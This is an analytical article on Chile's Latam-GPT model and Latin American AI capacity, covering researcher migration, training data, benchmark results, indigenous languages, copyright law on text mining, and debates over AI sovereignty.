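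Weintraub, a Chilean, was a professor at Stanford's business school when he worked with CENIA on a study of generative AI and jobs in Chile. The study found that half the workforce could do at least 30 percent of their tasks faster, and its results led to a free training programme for 68,000 workers. In 2026 El Mercurio described him as an academic at the University of Chile.

These cases show that some researchers return or collaborate from abroad, but not how many. People who come back to lead national projects are easier to notice than those who never write another paper with a Latin American colleague. Net migration figures include those who return, and in most countries more researchers still leave than arrive. The figures don't cover collaboration from abroad, which could be measured by counting joint publications. The index's makers could add this count fairly easily because OpenAlex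 records authors' institutions.

### Degrees, posts or equipment

More degrees are the right answer if the region has too few trained people. Katz's criticism is a reason to prefer shorter, more practical courses, planned with employers, over more doctorates. But if graduates leave because they can't find work, extra degrees will mostly train staff for other countries. Scholarships that require students to return from abroad have the same problem, because those students also need work when they come back.

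Countries with too few research jobs need professorships, five-year fellowships and positions that the state and a company fund jointly. Governments can also narrow the pay gap slightly by letting professors work part-time in industry or start companies, as Soto did with Zippedi. Buying equipment makes sense where researchers already have jobs and spend their time waiting for GPUs.

The evidence favours research posts, because doctorates are spreading quickly while the number of people who keep publishing barely grows. Posts are not especially expensive, either. At an assumed $60,000 a year for salary and other costs, the $3.5 million that SCAI-Lab will spend on computers would pay about a dozen researchers for five years. Chile probably needs both researchers and computers, since 90 GPUs are of little use without people who can use them.

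Research posts could also help put Soto and Durán's idea of sharing talent into practice. In 2025 Uruguay had eight accredited master's programmes in AI and no doctorate. A joint doctorate with a university in Chile or Brazil, combined with a research job in Montevideo, would let Uruguay's master's graduates continue their training without emigrating.

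## Language data, Latam-GPT and dependence on foreign AI

Soto said that foreign models contain data from Latin America, but only in "a fairly small proportion", according to an AFP report published in the Buenos Aires Times. Rivero (2026), in *LatamGPT Navigates the Gap Between Regional Aspiration and Market Realities*, repeats what Soto told the magazine Wired, that anyone who used these models to modernise the region's schools and asked for an example would probably hear about George Washington.

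CENIA built Latam-GPT to address this problem. The model scores slightly higher than its base model on questions about Latin America, but clearly lower on most general tests. The data and skills that the project produced may prove more valuable than the model.

### Three kinds of missing text

The project's promoters say that Spanish makes up about 4 percent of large models' training data and Portuguese about 2 percent, according to TeleSemana. Rivero gives 2 to 3 percent for Spanish and Portuguese data. Neither cites a measurement, and most leading developers don't publish the mix of languages in their data. The promoters' figures may well come from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers use, since they are close to the shares of Spanish and Portuguese in it.

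Text in Spanish and Portuguese is less scarce than it seems from the percentages. About 6 percent of the world's population speaks Spanish natively and about 3 percent speaks Portuguese, so each language's share of the text is only about a third below its share of native speakers. Four percent of the 15 trillion tokens that Meta used for Llama 3.1 would be 600 billion tokens, twice as much text as CENIA collected for Latam-GPT.

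Text about the region is harder to find. *Leveraging Wikidata for Geographically Informed Sociocultural Bias Dataset Creation* (2026) describes a set of cultural questions about Latin America and Spain. When the questions were in Spanish, the small model Llama 3.1-8B scored 76.0 on Spain and 69.2 on Spanish-speaking Latin America. A lack of Spanish can't explain that difference, although the questions about Spain may have been easier. Mistral-large, a much bigger model, scored 87.6 and 85.4, a gap of only about two points.

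CENIA's engineers ran into the same problem when they asked ChatGPT for the most recent relevant books and novels from Chile. It listed little besides the works of Pablo Neruda, and some of the titles did not exist, according to Context's *How Latam-GPT is building culturally relevant AI for the region*. Context reported that chatbots later gave better answers, including Gabriela Mistral and José Donoso. But Neruda died in 1973, Mistral in 1957 and Donoso in 1996, so even the better answers did not meet the request for recent books. The question is also hard for any model that can't search the web, Latam-GPT included, because its training data doesn't cover books published after it was trained.

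Text in indigenous languages is the scarcest. Quechua and Guaraní have millions of speakers but little text online, and Rapa Nui, the language of Easter Island, has very few fluent speakers.

### From Llama to Latam-GPT

CENIA started with Llama 3.1 70B, Meta's open model with 70 billion parameters. It then continued training the model on regional text, which adjusted the parameters to predict that text better. Omar Florez, who led this stage, explained the choice in slides for a 2026 conference in Lima. Training a model of the same size from scratch on two trillion tokens would have taken more than six times as much computation.

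The team first needed text. TeleSemana reports that about 60 institutions in 15 countries took part, while the model card, a description the LatamGPT Team (2026) published with the model, mentions more than 75 institutions and data from 20 countries. Florez lists universities, national libraries and congresses as sources, and says web crawlers had not yet reached many of them. The material includes court decisions from Buenos Aires, library records from Peru and school textbooks from Colombia, according to Brookings' *Latam-GPT and the search for AI sovereignty* (2025). bne IntelliNews' *Chile launches Latam-GPT in push for regional AI sovereignty* (2026) reports that the team also used synthetic text to fill gaps.

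The finished collection has about 297 billion tokens, but it is unclear how much of this came from the partners. Rivero counts 2.6 million documents. If these made up the whole collection, they would average more than 110,000 tokens each, about the length of a novel, yet according to Context they include Wikipedia entries. The collection therefore probably contains a good deal of other text. According to the model card, a data catalogue and a technical report will follow, which should show how much the partners contributed.

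The team trained the model in two phases, first on 240 billion tokens of general text and then on 60 billion tokens of higher-quality text and questions with answers. The main danger was forgetting, because adjusting a model to predict new text can damage what it learned from earlier text. Florez's slides show the score on MMLU, a common test of general knowledge, falling from 73 to 63 percent. To reduce forgetting, the team tried smaller adjustments and replay, which means mixing science and mathematics back into the training text. Finally, it fine-tuned the model on examples of instructions and good answers so that it would respond to requests instead of just continuing a text.

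Chile's president presented Latam-GPT on 10 February 2026, but developers could not download it until about the beginning of June. The model is covered by Meta's licence for Llama 3.1, which allows commercial use and changes to the model. Developers must credit Llama and follow Meta's acceptable-use rules. Companies that already had more than 700 million monthly users when Meta released Llama 3.1 also need Meta's permission.

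### How well it performs

CENIA released Latam-GPT without any test scores, so Vladimir Araujo's *Local Knowledge at a Price* (2026) compares it with the original Llama and two newer open models, Google's Gemma 4 and Alibaba's Qwen3.6. Araujo, a language-model researcher who has published with Soto, describes the article as friendly criticism.

The general tests were in Spanish. The regional test was CHOCLO, the Latam-GPT project's set of 104,847 questions about food, wildlife, geography, traditions and public figures. Another AI model judged whether each answer meant the same as the reference answer.

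| Test | Latam-GPT 70B | Llama 3.1 70B | Gemma 4 31B | Qwen3.6 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge and reasoning (MMLU-ProX) | 45.8 | 61.5 | 82.9 | 77.8 |
| School mathematics (MGSM) | 78.8 | 88.8 | 90.8 | 86.8 |
| Understanding emotions (EQ-Bench) | 69.0 | 75.4 | 78.1 | 77.7 |
| Medical exams (HeadQA) | 51.2 | 50.4 | 21.0 | 52.0 |
| Latin American knowledge (CHOCLO) | 39.5 | 37.6 | 31.3 | 27.1 |

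Gemma's score on the medical exams is worse than guessing, and Araujo blames a fault in the test. Latam-GPT did badly on the other general tests. It lost nearly 16 points on knowledge and reasoning, and two models less than half its size beat it easily. Some of the loss could come from weaker fine-tuning than Meta's rather than from the regional text.

Latam-GPT scores highest on CHOCLO, but most of its lead over the newer models comes from the original Llama, perhaps because a larger model can store more facts. Llama already beat Gemma by 6.3 points without the regional text, and CENIA's training added only 1.9. Araujo's conclusion that the regional text supplied facts the newer models had never seen is therefore partly right. With so many questions, the 1.9-point gain is too large to be chance, but it is small for training on 297 billion tokens.

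CENIA also helped write CHOCLO, the test that suits its model best. Its team generated the questions from Wikidata, an open database linked to Wikipedia. Outsiders can't check how closely the questions resemble the model's training text until the project publishes that text. A second CENIA test, Trueque, should be more realistic because it uses about 2,000 questions and answers from Latin Americans who chatted with a CENIA system for six months.

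Araujo did not test the leading commercial models, and nobody seems to have published their scores on CHOCLO. These models would probably do better than Gemma and Qwen, and many can look up a Peruvian dish on the web. CENIA's Carlos Aspillaga told Context that the project had chosen a niche "where we can actually outperform them". The published scores support a much weaker claim, that Latam-GPT outperforms two mid-sized open models.

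### Indigenous languages

Latam-GPT officially supports Spanish, Portuguese and English. Its training text covers indigenous peoples as a subject, and Araujo says it includes some text in their languages, but according to the model card, performance is limited outside the three supported languages. Support for indigenous languages is planned but not yet available.

CENIA researchers and the community on Easter Island built an AI translator for Rapa Nui. Jackeline Rapu, who leads the Rapa Nui Language Academy, told Context that the digital collection helps young people reconnect with the language.

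Small tools like this may suit these languages better than a big general model. A few fluent speakers can write and check the matched sentences a translator needs, whereas a general model learns mostly from large quantities of ordinary text. Quechua is also difficult because it builds long words from many endings, and software designed mainly for English tends to cut those words into pieces with little meaning. Brookings quotes CENIA's general manager as saying that representing the region's full diversity well would probably take "at least a decade".

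### Permission to use text

Text and data mining means using computers to find patterns in large collections of works. It usually requires copying the works, which needs the copyright owner's permission unless the law makes an exception. The European Union, Japan and Singapore have such exceptions, and American developers rely on fair use, a flexible rule whose limits the courts are still deciding. In 2024 no Latin American country had a specific exception for this kind of research, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2024). *Between Algorithms and Rights*, a comparison of countries in the region, also finds that most have no working exception for training AI.

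CENIA therefore had to negotiate with one institution after another. This surely made the collection smaller, since a library can approve the use of its own records but not of every newspaper and novel on its shelves. A copyright exception would have let CENIA copy works it could already access, but it wouldn't have obliged libraries to hand over collections that aren't online, so the project would still have needed agreements for its most unusual material.

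CENIA's careful approach also has a major weakness, because it added text obtained by agreement to Llama, which Meta had trained without asking most authors for permission. Several American writers sued Meta.

Chilean governments have tried several times to change copyright law. A 2024 bill from Gabriel Boric's government would have let anyone copy, adapt or distribute lawfully published works without permission or payment, provided they did so only for statistical analysis and not for "covert exploitation" of the works. After objections, that government narrowed the exception to non-profit scientific research, according to the country's press association, the Asociación Nacional de la Prensa de Chile (2026). A side-by-side comparison in *Propiedad intelectual y minería de datos en la llamada "ley miscelánea"* (Carrasco-Jiménez, 2026) shows that José Antonio Kast's government put the original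 wording into a large economic bill in April 2026. Members of Congress rejected it in May by 104 votes to 43, according to the development organisation Hivos.

The authors' society SCD argued that the article left authors, the weakest party, unprotected against large technology companies, according to Radio Nuevo Mundo's *SCD sobre el nuevo artículo que modifica la ley de propiedad intelectual* (2026). Carrasco-Jiménez objects that the article does not clearly define statistical analysis or exploitation. Companies could build databases of copied works and sell what they derived from them, and authors would be unable to trace the use.

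In July, CENIA's executive director defended a copyright exception for text mining in *Un esquema que ofrezca certeza jurídica* (Durán, 2026). He argues that miners work with text they can already access lawfully and that legal certainty would attract investment to Chile. His centre would benefit from the change, but he has a point. Foreign companies can train on Chilean books under other countries' laws, so a strict Chilean law mostly restricts Chilean developers.

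According to El Mostrador's *La tercera vida de artículo sobre IA* (2026), the finance minister promised a third version that month, but members of the Senate's finance committee doubted that it belonged in the economic bill. This version would let owners withdraw their works, as European law does. A letter in the newspaper Semanario Local (2026) replied that such a right does not by itself amount to the European model. CNN Chile's *Avanza en el Senado proyecto de ley* (2026) reported that in early November the Senate was still debating the separate AI bill.

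An opt-out helps authors only if they hear about it, and it helps indigenous communities even less. Copyright rarely covers traditional stories, which often have no known author. A university may hold recordings of a community's elders and agree to share them without asking anyone who speaks the language. Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand, licenses its language data on the condition that uses benefit Māori. CENIA could offer similar terms before it collects more indigenous text.

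### Participant or consumer?

At the launch, Soto said that Latam-GPT allows the region to join the AI revolution "as an active participant", according to Marca Chile. His best argument is that the project builds skills. He told Wired that Latin American researchers have had few chances to work inside large models, and compared them to people who want to study magnetic resonance imaging without a scanner. Rivero counts more than 200 collaborators on the project. Those who prepared the data, or saw a 70-billion-parameter model lose mathematical ability and tried to prevent it, learned things they could not have learned by using ChatGPT. Aspillaga thinks the chance to build this know-how may be gone in about five years.

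The partners also have agreements, a collection of text and a regional test that they can reuse with other models. In this sense Soto is right, at least for a few hundred specialists and their institutions.

Most people in the region will notice no change from Latam-GPT. In *What Does AI Sovereignty Mean for Latin America*, Levy Daniel (2026) argues that if it can't compete with the leading models, people will choose those models and the region will remain a consumer of foreign AI. Alejandro Barros of the University of Chile told AFP that the project's tiny budget gave it "no chance" against the leading models.

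Soto replies that Latam-GPT is a platform on which others can build applications, and was never meant to rival the global models. But developers choosing a platform still compare it with those models. One of his examples is software to help hospitals with logistical problems, which depends much more on reasoning than on knowledge of local culture. By Araujo's figures, a hospital would do better with Gemma, which also needs less than half as much memory as Latam-GPT. Latam-GPT makes more sense for Soto's other example, history lessons, though a school could also give a stronger model the national textbooks to consult.

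"Sovereignty" is the weakest part of the project's case, and Soto's phrase, "some independence", is more accurate. Levy Daniel complains that the organisers barely mentioned Llama or Amazon's cloud at the launch, although the project's website did mention them. She adds that Copuchat, the chatbot the team built to collect data from the public, runs on OpenAI's technology. The project's Hugging Face page calls Latam-GPT "built entirely in the region", which is true of CENIA's part of the work but not of the model it started from.

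Florez makes a better case for independence when he asks who decides which models get censored, priced out of reach or withdrawn. A ministry that runs a downloaded model on its own machines can keep using it whatever a foreign company does next, even if the model is a foreign one such as Gemma or Qwen. The region can therefore gain this kind of independence without training any models, as long as foreign companies keep releasing good open ones. Having people who know how to train models would protect the region if those releases stopped.

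In *La receta para una inteligencia artificial con sabor latinoamericano*, written for the digital-rights group Access Now, Giandana Gigena (2026) uses the launch to ask which steps the region should prioritize. Levy Daniel suggests deciding what Latin America needs to own and what it can safely rent or share. Courts and health ministries have good reasons to control their records and the machines that process them, but it is less clear why they would need to control a language model's parameters.

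Brookings describes a cheaper method than Latam-GPT's, called low-rank adaptation, which leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains small additional modules, for instance one for Argentine slang and another for Chilean health insurance. Developers can also give much smaller models further training. *Tucano 2 Cool*, a 2026 paper on Portuguese models, describes GAIA, a 4-billion-parameter Brazilian version of Gemma trained on about 13 billion more tokens. By the rule of six operations per parameter per token, this further training took roughly 400 times less computation than Latam-GPT.

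CENIA can fairly answer that it also adapted a foreign model, and that small modules may add style more easily than new facts. But the gain was 1.9 points, and a tenth of the training might have achieved much the same. CENIA could test this with little extra computing if it saved copies of the model at several stages of training.

Rivero warns that the big companies could make their own Latin American versions at little cost. Levy Daniel sees this as an opportunity for the partners to press foreign developers to include the collection in their training data. Araujo also thinks the text may outlast the model. Soto would be sceptical. He told Wired that "we cannot sit around waiting for" foreign companies to find time to ask what the region needs. The partners could build their own model and also press foreign developers to use the text, but they would have to ask contributors for permission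 again, because a national library that supported a public regional project may not want to supply Google.

### Use since the launch and the next version

Few people seem to use Latam-GPT so far. In late July 2026, the project's page on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models, listed 891 downloads of the model, a figure that normally covers the previous month. That figure excludes people who use the model through a hosting company such as Featherless, so the true number of users is higher. The project also offers a tiny model that estimates how predictable a text is, which had more than twice as many downloads. One user reported that Latam-GPT sometimes got stuck repeating one word.

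The model's size is one obstacle for the small organisations that Soto hopes will adapt it. Its parameters alone fill about 140 gigabytes of memory when each is stored in 16 bits, which in practice means at least two expensive GPUs. Digevo, a Chilean company, plans to use the model for customer service at airlines and shops. Brookings reported before the launch that several Chilean municipalities were testing it to reduce school dropout and improve health services. Neither CENIA nor the municipalities appear to have published results.

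CENIA intends to train future versions at the University of Tarapacá and to add indigenous languages. Florez also wants a version that handles images. The project has not said which model it will start from next time, and that choice may matter more than these additions. If CENIA repeated its training on Gemma 4, and the model lost as many points on knowledge and reasoning as Llama did, it would still score about 67. That is well above today's Latam-GPT, from a model less than half the size.
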